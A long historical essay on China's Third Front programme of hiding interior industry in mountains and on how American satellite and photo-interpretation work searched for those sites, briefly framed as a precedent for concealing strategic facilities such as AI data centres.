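# China's Third Front as a precedent for hiding strategic industry in mountains

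## What the Third Front was and how its sites were meant to be hidden

The Third Front was a programme under which China, between 1964 and 1980, built a second base of defence and heavy industry in the mountains of its western and central interior. English writers also call it the "third line", from the Chinese *sanxian*. Its planners expected a war with the United States or the Soviet Union, and they wanted factories that would keep working after the coastal cities were lost. They also ordered that the factories be hard to find. How well that worked, and with what drawbacks, bears on whether a state today could build something large and strategically important, such as the data centres behind advanced AI, without its rivals learning of it.

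### Why Mao ordered it

In the spring of 1964 China's economic planners were thinking mainly about food. The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's crash industrialisation drive of a few years before, had ended in a famine that killed around 30 million people. The planners' first sketch of the Third Five-Year Plan (1966 to 1970), dated 30 April, put feeding, clothing and supplying the population first and suitably strengthening defence second. It is included in the CPC Central Committee's *中共中央关于印发第三个五年计划的三个文件的通知* (1964), a notice with which the Communist Party leadership circulated three planning papers for comment. The sketch gave the defence industries 9 to 9.5 billion of the roughly 100 billion yuan planned for capital construction, such as new plants, railways and dams. The office in charge of those industries had wanted 11.7 billion to complete a small but self-contained arms industry by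 1970. The planners proposed 1972 instead, and admitted that they were not sure they had the balance right. Naughton's *The Third Front*, the 1988 article that opened the subject to Western scholars, cites a Chinese account that puts the coastal share of the original plan's spending at 70 per cent.

Five days before the date on that sketch, the War Department of the General Staff (1964) had reported that the economy would stand up badly to a surprise attack. Fourteen cities of more than a million people held about 60 per cent of the civil machinery industry, 50 per cent of the chemical industry and 52 per cent of the defence industry. The share was 72.7 per cent for aircraft and 77.8 per cent for warships. Most of the big cities lay in coastal areas within easy reach of bombers. The main rail junctions, bridges and harbours were close to them, so a raid on a city could also cut transport.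 Of the country's 232 large reservoirs, 52 lay near major transport lines. The department found no effective arrangements for keeping production going after a raid.

Mao took up the report. On 27 May he summoned Deng Xiaoping and a few other leaders and told them that a country needed a military rear in the age of the atom bomb, according to Meyskens's *The Third Front Campaign*. China did not yet have the bomb, and 200,000 Soviet troops stood on its northern border. Naughton notes that Lin Biao, the defence minister, had already marked out southern Anhui as a rear area for Shanghai in 1961.

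Deng and his colleagues feared another Great Leap, so at first they supported only surveys and a few selected projects. In early August 1964, after a reported clash with North Vietnamese boats in the Gulf of Tonkin, American aircraft bombed North Vietnam, and on 7 August Congress gave President Johnson broad authority to use force there. War between China and the United States suddenly looked close, so the leadership backed the programme.

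Historians disagree about how much of this was strategy. Naughton describes the Third Front as a response to a perceived threat and says China's leaders broadly supported it. Meyskens, in *Mao's Third Front*, argues that Mao used the tension abroad to wear down colleagues who did not want another industrial campaign. Li Danhui (2000), in *毛澤東的安全戰略思路及其轉變 1964–65*, also treats 1964 as a turning point, when Mao's fears of foreign enemies merged with his worries about China's political direction. The meeting records Meyskens uses show resistance until August, so his reading is hard to dismiss. If he is even partly right, some features of the programme may not have been considered responses to American bombers or spies.

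### Three fronts, and a smaller one in every province

Mao's plan divided the country by exposure to attack. The First Front was the coast and, in Meyskens's account, the north-west. The Second lay behind the coast, and the Third was the interior, where the state would retreat if it lost the rest. Work began in the south-west because the Americans in Vietnam seemed the nearest danger. In February 1965 the Party and the government set up a committee to direct it (China Daily, *Feb 26, 1965*, 2011). Later, when the Soviet Union seemed the greater threat, the effort spread into central and north-western China, eventually covering 13 provinces and autonomous regions.

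The Small Third Front was a separate reserve of provincial military industry. On 8 June 1964 Mao told the Politburo that every province should have its own military-industrial base, and the coastal and central provinces built theirs in whatever mountains they had. Lüthi (2008), in *The Vietnam War and China's Third-Line Defense Planning before the Cultural Revolution*, writes that construction of these bases began in the months after American marines landed in Vietnam in March 1965. Naughton (2024), in *The "Third Front" after Sixty Years*, reports that Shandong moved 16 machinery factories from its coastal cities into its own hills and sent six larger ones to the main Third Front outside the province. Shanghai's factories in southern Anhui employed at least 100,000 workers.

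### The siting rule

On 19 August 1964, less than two weeks after the vote in Congress, Li Fuchun, the head of state planning, and two colleagues sent Mao their measures against a surprise attack. Their *Report on How Our Country's Economic Construction Should Prepare Itself* (Li, Bo and Luo, 1964) proposed that all new projects, on every front, follow the principle of "dispersion, closeness to mountains, and concealment". The Chinese slogan became *kaoshan, fensan, yinbi*. *Afterlives of the Third Front* (Kendall and Meyskens, 2024) gives the rule in that form, applies it to key factories, and adds that in certain cases the factory should go into a cave, which the August report does not mention.

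*Kaoshan* means leaning on a mountain, so a plant should sit against a slope or in a narrow valley. *Fensan* means to divide and scatter, and under the August report projects were not to cluster in particular cities or areas. *Yinbi* is usually translated "hidden" or "concealed", but in ordinary military Chinese it also means taking cover, which a soldier may do even when he knows the enemy has seen him. *Jindong*, the added term, means to enter a cave. The wording was never quite fixed. Meyskens (2015), in *Third Front Railroads and Industrial Modernity in Late Maoist China*, quotes an early version from documents on the steel town of Panzhihua that includes concealment, mountains and caves but not dispersal.

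The slogan combines two aims, surviving an air attack and escaping notice, which overlap less than it suggests. A ridge or a cave roof protects machinery even when the enemy has its coordinates. Scattering workshops limits what any single bomb can destroy, whether or not the enemy knows where they are. But twenty small plants need twenty access roads, and to someone searching from above, a new road up an empty valley is a signature, meaning a trace of a site that an outsider can observe. Railway planning had a similar effect. Meyskens found that project managers often routed main lines at a distance from major plants for security, and then had to build extra roads and spurs to reach the plants.

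The planning documents stress survival far more than concealment. The General Staff's April report discusses cities, factories, junctions and reservoirs as targets, but does not mention spies, reconnaissance aircraft or satellites. The August report lists "concealment" alongside shelters, underground railways and the revival of an air-defence committee. In January 1965 Mao called on Beijing and other large cities, which nobody could have expected to hide, to dig shelters big enough for people, production and transport. Documents that Meyskens found in Beijing's archive show a similar purpose behind the city's first subway, which engineers extended into the western hills so that the leadership could escape in wartime. He writes that the remote sites were meant to keep plants out of sight of enemy bombers. Concealment in this sense only had to keep bombers from finding their aiming points,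 probably for the length of a war.

A rule about where to put buildings could at best hide their location. To conceal what a factory made even if someone found it, the state relied on other measures, including code numbers, political screening of recruits and a ban on naming the programme in public.

Planners also did not always follow the rule. Looking back in 2024, Naughton notes that most projects did go to remote mountain sites, and some went underground, but others were built in ordinary locations, such as two plants on the edge of the Sichuan city of Luzhou. Meyskens points out that the favoured terrain closely resembled the Communist base areas of the 1920s to 1940s and the stops on the Long March. He suspects that the leaders were preparing for the kind of war they had already fought, in which remoteness had helped them survive against enemies without satellites.

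### What China built, and what it spent

Construction came in two bursts. The first ran from 1964 to late 1966, when the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies inside the Party, threw it into disorder. The second brought hundreds of new projects and began in 1969, after Chinese and Soviet troops fought on the border and Beijing feared an invasion or a nuclear strike.

Third Front plants were created in three ways. Under the August report, ministries were to move existing factories whole where they could, "with careful planning and in steps". Where they could not, particularly with arms and machinery works, they were to split the enterprise in two and send one part inland. They were to build everything else from scratch. Meyskens counts 380 relocated industrial work units in one passage and nearly 400 state enterprises in another. (A work unit, or *danwei*, was the workplace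 that also housed, fed and schooled its people.) The Hanjiang Machine Tool Factory, for example, moved from Shanghai to the mountains outside Hanzhong in Shaanxi. Some of Shanghai's factories in southern Anhui were copies of parent plants that stayed in the city.

Chongqing Daily's *西南铝* (2024) gives the dates for a newly built plant, Plant 112, an aluminium works in Chongqing now called Southwest Aluminium. Builders broke ground on 1 July 1965. The plant cast its first large ingot in November 1969, rolled its first alloy plate in July 1970 and brought a 30,000-ton forging press into use in September 1974. Keeping the site inconspicuous through nine years of building would have been hard. A relocated plant is harder to hide for a different reason: it leaves an empty workshop in a coastal city and former colleagues who know at least that it has gone. This contrast is an inference from how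 the plants came about; the planning documents do not discuss it.

The Third Front comprised more than 1,100 large and medium-sized projects, which took nearly 40 per cent of the national budget for capital construction between 1964 and 1980. Kendall and Meyskens estimate that the workforce consisted of four million urban workers who moved inland with their families and 11 million rural people who came as temporary builders. *The Third Front Campaign*, by Meyskens, gives the same total of 15 million but counts only about one million from the cities. The four million figure is probably better, because Meyskens co-wrote the 2024 article and it cites his own book for the calculation, but the discrepancy makes it uncertain. Building the railways alone took roughly 5.5 million people, more than 80 per cent of them from rural militias, and added over 8,000 kilometres of track in the west.

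Published figures for the Third Front's cost differ by a factor of ten. Chongqing Daily gives 2,052亿 yuan, or 205.2 billion, since 亿 means a hundred million. Meyskens's book gives 20.5 billion, but says on the same page that the programme cost more than the First Five-Year Plan and the Great Leap together. The draft plan of 1964 puts budgeted capital construction at 49.3 billion yuan for the First Five-Year Plan and 92.5 billion for the Second, the period that contains the Great Leap. Only the larger figure exceeds their total of 141.8 billion. It also fits the 40 per cent share, because it implies a national total of about 513 billion over some sixteen years. The smaller figure would imply about 51 billion, hardly more than China had spent in the five years of the First Plan alone. The right figure is therefore 205 billion yuan, and the smaller one looks like an error in converting the Chinese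 unit. The 205 billion covers only construction and leaves out the long-run costs of operating plants at these sites.

Rapprochement with the United States in 1972 eased the fear of war and removed much of the reason for haste, so the big push subsided. But about a third of the construction budget still went to finishing existing projects until the late 1970s, when the leadership turned its attention back to the coast. More than half of the major rail lines did not operate until after 1973, so much of the Third Front was still under construction during most of the years when China's leaders most feared an attack.

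### What there was to hide

The phrase "Third Front construction" first appeared in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, on 13 January 1978. It was near the end of a page-four article about Zhang Xianzhong, a worker in Hubei who had fought a fire at a cotton-processing plant and had once "participated in Third Front construction". The article did not explain the phrase. Meyskens thinks most readers could not have explained it either, and that those who could would have feigned ignorance. Naughton, however, recalls that everyone in China knew the general story because nearly everyone had some part in it.

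People could have known about the Third Front without knowing its name. While it was being built, the press reported individual projects but not that they belonged to one programme, so someone could uncover the programme by collecting these reports. Naughton did this in 1982 at a university library in Wuhan, soon after the absolute ban on mentioning the programme ended. He copied each reference to it, and each firm's admission that it had taken part, onto an index card. He left China with more than a hundred cards, and his 1988 article grew out of them.

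A state that hides an industrial site may be hiding any of four facts: the site's location, function, status (whether it is running) and output. An outsider may know one of these for years without knowing the next.

The siting rule was meant to conceal where the factories were. The Australian Consulate-General Chengdu's *Third Front Construction* (2020) notes that the state treated the precise positions of the south-western factories as national security secrets.

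A site's function can stay secret even when the site is in plain view. The military electronics complex in Guizhou was called 083 Base Area, and someone who heard that name or drove past one of the plants would not have learned from the name that the work there was electronics.

The best example of a site whose status remained unclear years later is a rear base for China's nuclear industry. The nuclear ministry wrote in the 1980s that it had begun the base in 1966 and brought it into production in stages around 1970. Naughton guessed in 1988 that this might be a project on the Hunan-Hubei border, which he thought the builders may have abandoned because it was too remote. He could find no official confirmation either way.

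Output is the hardest of the four to judge from outside, and secrecy could hide low output as easily as high output. Naughton writes that many Third Front plants produced nothing, and that many others made tiny batches more or less by hand. An analyst who found such a plant and estimated its production from the size of its sheds would have overestimated how many weapons China had.

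## How American intelligence searched the Chinese interior

After the Great Leap Forward collapsed in 1961, China stopped publishing usable figures on its industry. Foreign visitors saw little beyond model communes and dams, and companies that sold China complete plants often did not learn where the equipment went. *Chinese Industry from the Air* (Tomlinson 1967), an article for the CIA's internal journal, described how aerial photographs helped to supply the missing information. Tomlinson thought that the photographs, combined with older records and scattered reports, were about as useful for studying Chinese industry as the official statistical yearbook was for studying Soviet industry. But his best examples were large steel and aluminium works in cities that analysts already knew. The siting rule tended to produce sites that were harder to interpret in photographs, such as a few machine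 shops in a side valley.

### Aircraft, satellites and informants

Pilots from Taiwan flew American U-2 spy planes over the mainland until 1968. On a clear U-2 photograph, an analyst could measure the side of a building to within 5 feet and its height to within 10 feet.

Satellites covered far more ground. CORONA, the first American photographic satellite, could capture thousands of square miles in one picture. A camera's ground resolution is roughly the size of the smallest detail an analyst can distinguish from its surroundings. The CIA's *Corona* (1995), a volume of declassified documents, lists resolutions of 40 feet for the first camera and 5 feet for the last, which flew from 1967 to 1972. From 1962 the satellites also photographed each target from two angles, so analysts could see it in three dimensions.

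GAMBIT, first launched in July 1963, photographed much smaller areas in more detail. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, it covered about 120 square nautical miles at a time. Its resolution improved from about 4 feet to about 2 feet by 1966, and a camera introduced that year commonly reached 6 inches. HEXAGON, first launched in June 1971, took over wide-area searches from CORONA, with a best resolution of about 2 to 3 feet. By the early 1970s, a wide-area photograph could show detail that had required GAMBIT a few years earlier.

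None of these satellites provided continuous coverage. The United States flew 38 missions with the first GAMBIT camera in about four years, each lasting one to eight days. It launched 52 CORONA satellites of one model between 1964 and 1969, or about nine a year, and analysts could see the pictures only after a capsule brought the film back to earth. CORONA photographed Yongbyon, the North Korean nuclear centre, 36 times between 1965 and 1972, or about once every ten weeks. Cloud made the gaps uneven, and the Sichuan basin is overcast for much of the year. Builders could put up a small factory between good pictures, but could hardly finish a steelworks or a railway in that time.

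Analysts could use other sources to decide where to point a camera or which film to examine. Intercepted communications first led American intelligence to Arzamas-16, the secret Soviet nuclear weapons laboratory, which a U-2 photographed in February 1960. In 1952 analysts had used purported intercepts to follow shipments of rails to Chongqing for new lines in the south-west. Refugees and travellers could add details that photographs could not show, such as what a factory made or which town its workers came from. For a 1959 study of a Soviet uranium complex, CIA analysts combined U-2 pictures with ground photographs, refugees' accounts, clandestine reports and published literature.

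### From a cleared field to a named factory

American photo-interpreters, who identified installations from aerial or satellite photographs, worked chiefly at the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC). To find a new site, they could compare wide-area film of a district with older film of the same ground. Construction was visible early because builders had to clear and level the land first. Later pictures might show an access road or a rail spur, then a security fence and finished offices.

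The interpreter then looked for familiar shapes. A steel works had blast furnaces and coke ovens, and a refinery had a field of storage tanks. An aluminium smelter had very long buildings, called potrooms, next to large transformers. Measurements helped distinguish plants that looked alike.

A sharper picture could help when the shape was ambiguous. GAMBIT often photographed Chinese nuclear plants at an angle so that interpreters could see the size and shape of their transformers. The CIA knew what Soviet transformers could do, so it could estimate how much electricity a plant used and, from that, how much nuclear material it produced.

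Interpreters also compared new sites with older ones and qualified their conclusions accordingly. In early reports on the nuclear complex near Jiuquan, in Gansu, they considered its nuclear purpose "only suspect". By August 1964, after further photography, they called it a "probable" atomic energy complex. They had compared it with Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, among other sites. American intelligence at first took Baotou for a plutonium plant, but it actually made a uranium compound used in preparing fuel, and such errors made comparisons less reliable.

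Interpreters also had to judge whether a plant was running. Tomlinson considered smoke, steam and dust the clearest signs, but they usually showed only that a plant was active. The number of railway wagons nearby was often a better guide to how busy it was. Stockpiles of coal or ore could mislead, since a busy plant might have used up its stock. Plants with large furnaces were easier to follow, because operators kept the furnaces hot for long periods. An interpreter who saw one running in March and again in September could fairly assume that it had run in between.

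Aluminium output was unusually easy to estimate. Analysts used a rule of thumb of one ton of metal a year for every square yard of potroom floor, so the roughly 80,000 square yards at Fushun in the north-east implied a capacity of about 80,000 tons. Earlier reports had given a planned capacity of 100,000 tons. Estimates for the Wuhan steel works depended much more on earlier reports. Analysts knew the volume of its three blast furnaces and the size of its steel furnaces from other sources, and used the photographs mainly to judge that the plant had been busy throughout 1966. They estimated its output that year at about 2 million tons of pig iron and well over 1 million tons of crude steel.

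A factory begun after the blackout of 1961 would usually have had no such file. If it made machine parts or electronics, it might also have had no distinctive shape and given off little smoke. Tomlinson gave the American example of two leading titanium producers that worked in old steel mills whose outward appearance had not changed. An interpreter with only a photograph would probably have identified them as steel mills. So a state could hide a plant's function by using an ordinary building, without having to put it in the mountains.

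### A tip about Peng Hsien

In spring 1965 the CIA's economic analysts asked its photographic division to check reports of unidentified construction around Peng Hsien, now Pengzhou, near Chengdu in Sichuan. (American files of the period use Wade-Giles and postal spellings, such as Hupeh for Hubei and Kansu for Gansu.) The division replied on 15 April with a short memorandum, *Construction Activity Peng Hsien, Communist China* (1965).

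American photo interpreters searched everything within 25 miles of the town, an area of about 1,960 square miles. CORONA could show that area in one picture, while GAMBIT would have needed about a dozen. The interpreters found a new factory about eight miles north-west of the town, on land that farmers had been cultivating in an earlier photograph. The site now held two probable machine shops, an assembly building, a possible office block and some smaller structures. Builders were still working on what might be a steam plant.

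The tip and the older photograph revealed the site's location. The interpreters thought the plant might do light fabrication but recorded its function as unknown. It had no railway, so they could not judge its activity by counting wagons. It is unclear from the released memorandum who had reported the construction, or whether this was the factory they meant.

It is also uncertain whether the plant belonged to the Third Front. Its buildings were almost complete only eight months after China's leaders backed the programme, so work may have started before that decision. The search is still good evidence that American intelligence, given a rough location, could find a modest factory in that terrain before it was finished.

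### Trenches in 65 cities

The CIA's *Military Deployment Dispersal and Defensive Activity in China* (February 1970) is a photographic study of military forces rather than factories, but it is useful because China was then trying to disperse and camouflage things on short notice. Interpreters compared photographs taken between August 1968 and November 1969, mainly of areas along the Soviet and Mongolian borders and opposite Taiwan.

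Before Chinese and Soviet troops fought on Zhenbao Island in March 1969, American photo interpreters had seen no widespread Chinese reaction to the Soviet build-up. By that autumn they could see dispersed aircraft at nine airfields and dispersed ground weapons at 17 facilities. At Wushatala, in Xinjiang, they could still count 20 fighters, although 11 had been scattered over the eastern half of the airfield.

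Camouflage did not always work. Chinese crews had rebuilt and camouflaged anti-aircraft positions in Baotou, Shenyang, Anshan and Tianjin, but photo interpreters still found at least 38 of them. This count does not show how often camouflage failed, because it excludes any positions the interpreters missed.

In late October and early November 1969, trenches for people appeared in civilian and military areas of at least 65 cities. Almost none were visible in photographs from earlier that year, so interpreters could date this nationwide defensive effort to within a few weeks. Open trenches in cities were much easier to spot than a workshop in a valley, but interpreters still needed good earlier photographs for comparison. At Anshan, the earlier coverage was too poor for them to rule out that the city's modified gun positions had already been there.

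### The new factories of Hubei

Three years later the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC) surveyed the whole of Hubei, the central province where much of the second burst of Third Front building took place. Its report, *Developments in Hupeh Province, China* (1973), used photographs from October to December 1972, with cloud-free coverage of 90 per cent of the province. CORONA had flown its last mission in May 1972, so the wide-area film probably came from HEXAGON.

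The interpreters listed 43 industrial installations that were expanding or under construction, six of them newly identified, though the released copy does not mark which six. The list includes a cluster of fabrication and light-industry plants around Yichang and Zhijiang on the Yangzi, others at Yuan'an and Gucheng, an oil refinery and a possible aircraft plant at Jingmen, and vehicle factories in Wuhan. The interpreters had recognised the siting rule from the facilities' locations. Many stood in rural, mountainous areas, spread along connected valleys that gave them "natural concealment and protection".

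New railways helped analysts make sense of the building work. One line was to link Wuhan with Chongqing, and the other ran south from Luoyang across the province. NPIC observed that the railway construction was closely related to the industrial expansion alongside it. Railways are hard to conceal because they need long, continuous earthworks, and Tomlinson had already noted that photographs gave a direct and accurate record of new lines in remote parts of China. Even where a main line kept clear of the plants, analysts could narrow their search by following it and examining the neighbouring valleys.

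Links of this kind also exposed underground sites. At one Hubei airfield, taxiways led to tunnel entrances in two aircraft shelters. Interpreters had traced an underground telephone and telegraph line across the province, and they found 12 radio relay stations about 30 nautical miles apart, many with control buildings in bunkers. In 1984 NPIC identified a reserve national command centre under a mountain just west of Beijing, where underground construction reportedly began in the 1950s. According to the historian Matthew Aid, as cited by the National Security Archive, the discovery came from satellite pictures of troops removing large quantities of rock and soil during an upgrade.

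The Hubei survey was much weaker on what the factories made. Of the 43 entries on its list, 29 have only general labels such as "fabrication plant", "light industry" or "industrial complex". They include the largest site in the survey, a complex at Shiyan with more than 140 large buildings, which the interpreters called unidentified. The other 14 entries name or suggest a product, and eight of those are for sites in or near Wuhan, an old industrial city.

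Mountain siting alone may not explain the difference. Ten of the 14 plants with a named or suggested product were operating at least in part, compared with two of the 29 others. A plant that has not started work has no finished goods in the yard for an interpreter to see. Sixteen entries are labelled "externally complete", meaning that the buildings looked finished but might not have contained any machines. A systematic search had found most of these locations, but the function and status of many plants remained unclear, partly because they were not yet doing much.

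### When analysts saw a single programme

American intelligence had heard about industry moving inland long before 1964. The CIA's *Movement of Shanghai Industries to Interior* (1951) described an earlier relocation. In another CIA report, *Chinese Shift Northeast Industries to Northwest in Preparation for Possible World Conflict*, informants described new inland plants as preparation for a retreat towards the Soviet Union in another war. Neither report concerned the Third Front, but they show that the idea of a wartime industrial rear was familiar.

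By July 1973 at the latest, NPIC's interpreters had recognized that construction in Hubei followed patterns they had seen in other parts of China, and they said so in their Hubei survey. They did not use the terms "Third Front" or "third line", or describe the new factories as part of a relocation from the coast.

Analysts would have had great difficulty establishing from photographs that a factory had been relocated. A picture of a new machine shop does not show where its lathes and workers came from. Analysts would have had to connect the shop with a factory that had closed in Shanghai or Shenyang, and the many plants that were entirely new or offshoots of existing factories had no closed counterpart. They might have learned of a connection from a refugee, a letter or a local newspaper.

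The National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC) may have made the national picture harder to see by organizing its surveys by region. Some covered a province or military region, such as *Major Developments in Ground Forces, Honan Province, China* (1973), while others covered one type of installation within a region, such as *Newly Identified Thermal Powerplants in Peking Military Region, China* (1972). This was a practical way to keep track of targets, but what unified the Third Front was a budget and a set of orders, which photographs could not show.

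It is unclear when analysts elsewhere in the American government recognised the programme. Naughton observed in 1988 that Western accounts of China's development had given it too little weight because Chinese writers had avoided discussing it. He was writing about published scholarship, and people with access to classified reports may have understood more. The available evidence suggests that analysts had recognised the pattern by 1973 at the latest, but it gives no firm date for when they recognised the programme itself.

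### What the files leave out

The National Photographic Interpretation Center's 1974 survey of Gansu, *Kansu Province China*, left only three facilities unidentified. All three were cave-type underground sites, one at a missile test centre in the Gobi Desert and two near Lanzhou. This suggests that caves were good at hiding a site's function even after interpreters had found the entrance. The count includes only places that somebody had noticed, so it does not show how many sites NPIC had missed.

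Censors removed other information when the documents were declassified. The Gansu survey's table of contents lists a section on nuclear facilities, but in the released copy the paragraph numbers jump from 58 to 66 where that section should be. Elsewhere in the survey, however, the censors left references to a plutonium plant near Yumen and to anti-aircraft guns that apparently defended the Lanzhou gaseous diffusion plant, which enriched uranium. The concentration of guns, 146 at two nearby installations, itself suggested that something important was close by.

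Missing dates make it hard to tell how long a site stayed hidden. In the Peng Hsien memorandum, the CIA withheld the dates of the photographs in which interpreters saw fields, then nearly finished buildings, then an almost complete factory. A historian could use those dates to estimate how long after construction began American intelligence found the site, but without them the memorandum shows only that it had done so by mid-April 1965. Many of the photograph dates in the Hubei survey are missing too.

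The public record of National Intelligence Estimates, the agreed written judgements of the American intelligence agencies, also has gaps. The CIA has released more than seventy of these estimates in its *China Collection*, but the National Intelligence Council's *Selected China NIEs, 1948-1976* contains some early assessments only in summary. Even a complete estimate might give the agencies' conclusion but omit the photograph or informant behind it.

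A count of the declassified reports would overstate how often American intelligence found its targets, because a site it never noticed would have no file to declassify. The original film could partly correct this. According to the USGS's *Declassified Intelligence Satellite Photographs* (2008), the United States released, in two batches in 1995 and 2002, more than 990,000 pictures taken from 1959 to 1980. A researcher who knows a factory's location from Chinese records could check whether the satellites missed it or photographed it without anyone recognising it.

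The released files show that, at particular dates, American analysts knew of sites whose purpose they could not establish. In 1974, for example, NPIC had located three caves in Gansu without knowing what they were for. The files do not show whether any foreign state has identified all of China's special weapons sites, meaning those for nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work. It may be true that none has, but to confirm this outsiders would need China's complete list and the current files of every foreign intelligence service, including Russia's. The NPIC surveys count only the sites interpreters had found and give no total for comparison. The answer also depends on whether "identified" means knowing a site's location or also its function, which was still unknown for the Gansu caves.

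## Panzhihua steel and the Shiyan truck works

Unlike a workshop, the steelworks at Panzhihua, in southern Sichuan, and the truck factory at Shiyan, in north-western Hubei, could not be hidden in a side valley, because each was as big as a town and needed a railway. Even so, the files suggest that American analysts had an incomplete picture of both. They had counted the buildings at Shiyan without knowing what the place made. A 1971 report predicted a steel centre in the region around Panzhihua, where one was already making steel.

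### A steelworks beside its ore

Panzhihua lies near the border with Yunnan, on steep slopes above the Jinsha River, the upper course of the Yangzi. Its official name at the time was Dukou, which American files spell "Tu-k'ou". The gorge suited the siting rule, and it also had the raw materials a steelworks needs, with iron ore close by and coal in the region. Naughton traces the discovery of the ore deposit to surveys made during the war with Japan, when many factories and workers had moved to Sichuan.

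The Panzhihua steelworks needed the Chengdu–Kunming railway, but construction of the works began in 1965 before the line was finished, so the first machinery and materials had to come in by road. Mao said of the Third Front that the planners could use his salary if money ran short and go by donkey if there was no road. The works made its first iron in 1970, first steel in 1971 and first rolled steel in 1974. In *Mao's Secret Factories in Cold War China*, a review of Meyskens's book, Lüthi (2020) writes that the railway also entered service in 1970, just as Chinese support for North Vietnam was winding down.

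The railway was a far bigger job than the steelworks it served. According to Meyskens, it ran for 1,100 kilometres and had 991 bridges and 427 tunnels, which made up 40 per cent of its length. About 734,000 people worked on it between 1964 and 1970, nearly half of them from rural militias. About 2,100 members of the army's Railway Corps died, and another 235 people died on the Dukou branch line. The main line passed at a distance from the steelworks for security, so crews had to build extra track and roads to connect the two.

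Even with so many bridges and tunnels, about 660 kilometres of the main line ran over open ground. Crews also had to dump the rock from each tunnel near its mouth. A clear photograph of the gorge taken after 1970 would probably have shown a steelworks with its furnaces running.

It is harder to say when American analysts first did so. The CIA's *Expansion of Chinese Iron and Steel Plants* used photographs to study 31 plants, which its analysts thought made up nearly all of the industry. Dukou (now Panzhihua) is not on the list. The analysts also searched for a steelworks reported at Xichang, about 150 kilometres north of Panzhihua on the route of the railway, and found nothing. The Xichang report may have been a garbled rumour about Panzhihua, but that is a guess. Censors removed the dates of the photographs, so the search may have taken place before there was much to see at either place.

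The CIA's *Communist China*, a December 1971 memorandum on the iron and steel industry, reported that finds of iron ore and coal in the Sichuan–Yunnan area suggested a major steel centre might be developed there "before long". By then, Panzhihua had been making iron for more than a year. The memorandum identified the right industry and region but seems to have expected the development too late.

They may have known more than they wrote in the memorandum, which was classified Secret. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's survey of Hubei was Top Secret and carried the codeword RUFF, which restricted satellite findings to specially cleared readers. An economist who had seen a picture of the furnaces might have had to leave them out of a Secret paper. The prediction is therefore weak evidence that the satellites had missed Panzhihua.

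The CIA economists gave three reasons for the industry's move inland and southward: new deposits of raw materials, an effort to industrialise the hinterland, and "a policy of strategic dispersal of basic industry". They wrote this 19 months before the Hubei survey. So at least some American analysts had recognised by the end of 1971 that a defence policy was influencing where China located its industry, though they did not call it the Third Front.

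A steelworks is also easier to find if it has to be near ore. A planner who needs a large deposit has only a few gorges to choose from, and a foreign analyst who knows where the deposits are can search those gorges.

### Railways begun before the survey

The railways of the second burst of construction were built more hurriedly. From 1969 to 1972 the Party told builders to survey, design and build all at once, a policy called the Three Simultaneities (*san bian*). Meyskens found records of the resulting arguments in provincial archives. Technicians asked for more time because they lacked machinery and materials. Managers, by then usually military men, often accused them of "slavish comprador philosophy", roughly a servile faith in foreign ways, and set an even shorter deadline.

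Crews built before surveyors had established whether the ground would hold, and sometimes before anyone had drawn a design. Some used dirt and straw instead of cement, or timber instead of iron and steel. The Xiangfan–Chongqing railway, which passed through the Shiyan area, opened in 1973 but was not really ready for use until 1979. The Beijing–Liuzhou and Hunan–Guizhou lines had similar problems.

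Meyskens partly defends building poor railways. In 1969 China's leaders thought a Soviet invasion might be close, so a bad railway may have seemed better than none, and the army had made good use of poor track in the Korean War. But only one major Third Front line was finished before 1970.

Haste probably also made the lines more conspicuous, though Meyskens does not draw this inference. Work on the Xiangfan–Chongqing line went on for six more years, which kept work gangs and supply traffic along a route that foreign analysts were already watching.

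A CIA report traced the construction of that route, which it called the Wuhan–Chongqing line. By the end of 1966, trains could run from Wuhan to near Guanghua, about 90 kilometres east of Shiyan. Work on the roadbed then stopped, but a crew kept building a large bridge over the Han River through the Cultural Revolution and finished it in late 1969. Roadbed construction then resumed towards the north-west, while other crews started from Chongqing to meet it. The CIA expected the whole line to be about 1,200 kilometres long. Meyskens gives 915 kilometres because he counts only from Xiangfan. The analysts recognised that it would be the first direct railway between the Sichuan basin and eastern China. The CIA later devoted a whole report to such lines, *China Railroad Construction Since 1970* (1974).

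They could follow this work without knowing about any factory at Shiyan, but it drew their attention to the valleys where the truck works stood.

### A truck factory in many valleys

The Second Automobile Works, later called Dongfeng, was a new plant rather than a relocated one. Large-scale construction began at Shiyan in 1969. The works began series production of its first model, a military truck, about six years later, in 1975, and its main civilian truck followed in 1978.

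By late 1972 the site covered about 45 square nautical miles (155 square kilometres), according to the National Photographic Interpretation Center. Its figures imply that the buildings scattered across the site had a total floor area of more than 740,000 square metres, equal to about half of one per cent of the site's area.

The survey did not connect the place with trucks, but the place was almost certainly the Second Automobile Works, judging by its name, coordinates and size.

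This kind of layout is worse for a truck factory than for many other plants, because engines, axles, frames and cabs all have to reach the same assembly line in the right numbers. In a compact factory they can travel by conveyor or a short internal road, but here the workshops were in separate valleys, so parts had to go down one valley and up another before assembly. The works needed more vehicles and drivers to move its own parts, and larger stocks in case a delivery was late.

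The military benefit of dispersing the works is also uncertain. One bomb could not destroy the whole works, but a truck needs all of its main parts, so a raid that wrecked the only engine shop, or a bridge on the road from it, could stop assembly while most of the buildings were still standing. Dispersal protects production best when each site can operate alone, which the shops of a single truck factory cannot do. This is an inference from the layout, since no war ever tested it.

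Dispersal may have helped to hide the factory's function by making it look less like a vehicle plant. In the same survey, the interpreters labelled nine other sites as certain, probable or possible vehicle plants, including a truck subassembly plant at Suixian and seven plants in Wuhan, but they could not identify the largest vehicle works in the province, at Shiyan. However, Shiyan was still under construction, while the other nine were at least partly in operation. If the interpreters could not identify the works because it was unfinished, it would have lost much of its cover once production began.

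### How a remote plant enlarges its own trace

A factory in a coastal city can use the existing port, railway yard, power grid and housing, whereas one in an empty valley needs them built. The planners could make the workshop itself less conspicuous, but every service they added left its own signature, often over a wider area than the plant.

The Xiangfan–Chongqing railway took 1.3 million workers, and the north–south line through Hubei, from Jiaozuo to Zhicheng, took nearly 1.2 million in 1970 and 1971 alone. For comparison, Meyskens cites the first railway across the United States, which was about 3,000 kilometres long and never employed more than 100,000 people. The Chinese totals count everyone who took part, so they overstate how many were there on a given day. Even so, very large groups of men walked to remote sites, sometimes for days. They slept in tents or local homes, and in rammed-earth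 houses if they stayed. Local histories from Shaanxi record widespread rural food shortages when railway building was at its height in the early 1970s, probably in part because so many farm workers were away. A traveller or refugee from one of these districts could have known that something large was going on without seeing a factory.

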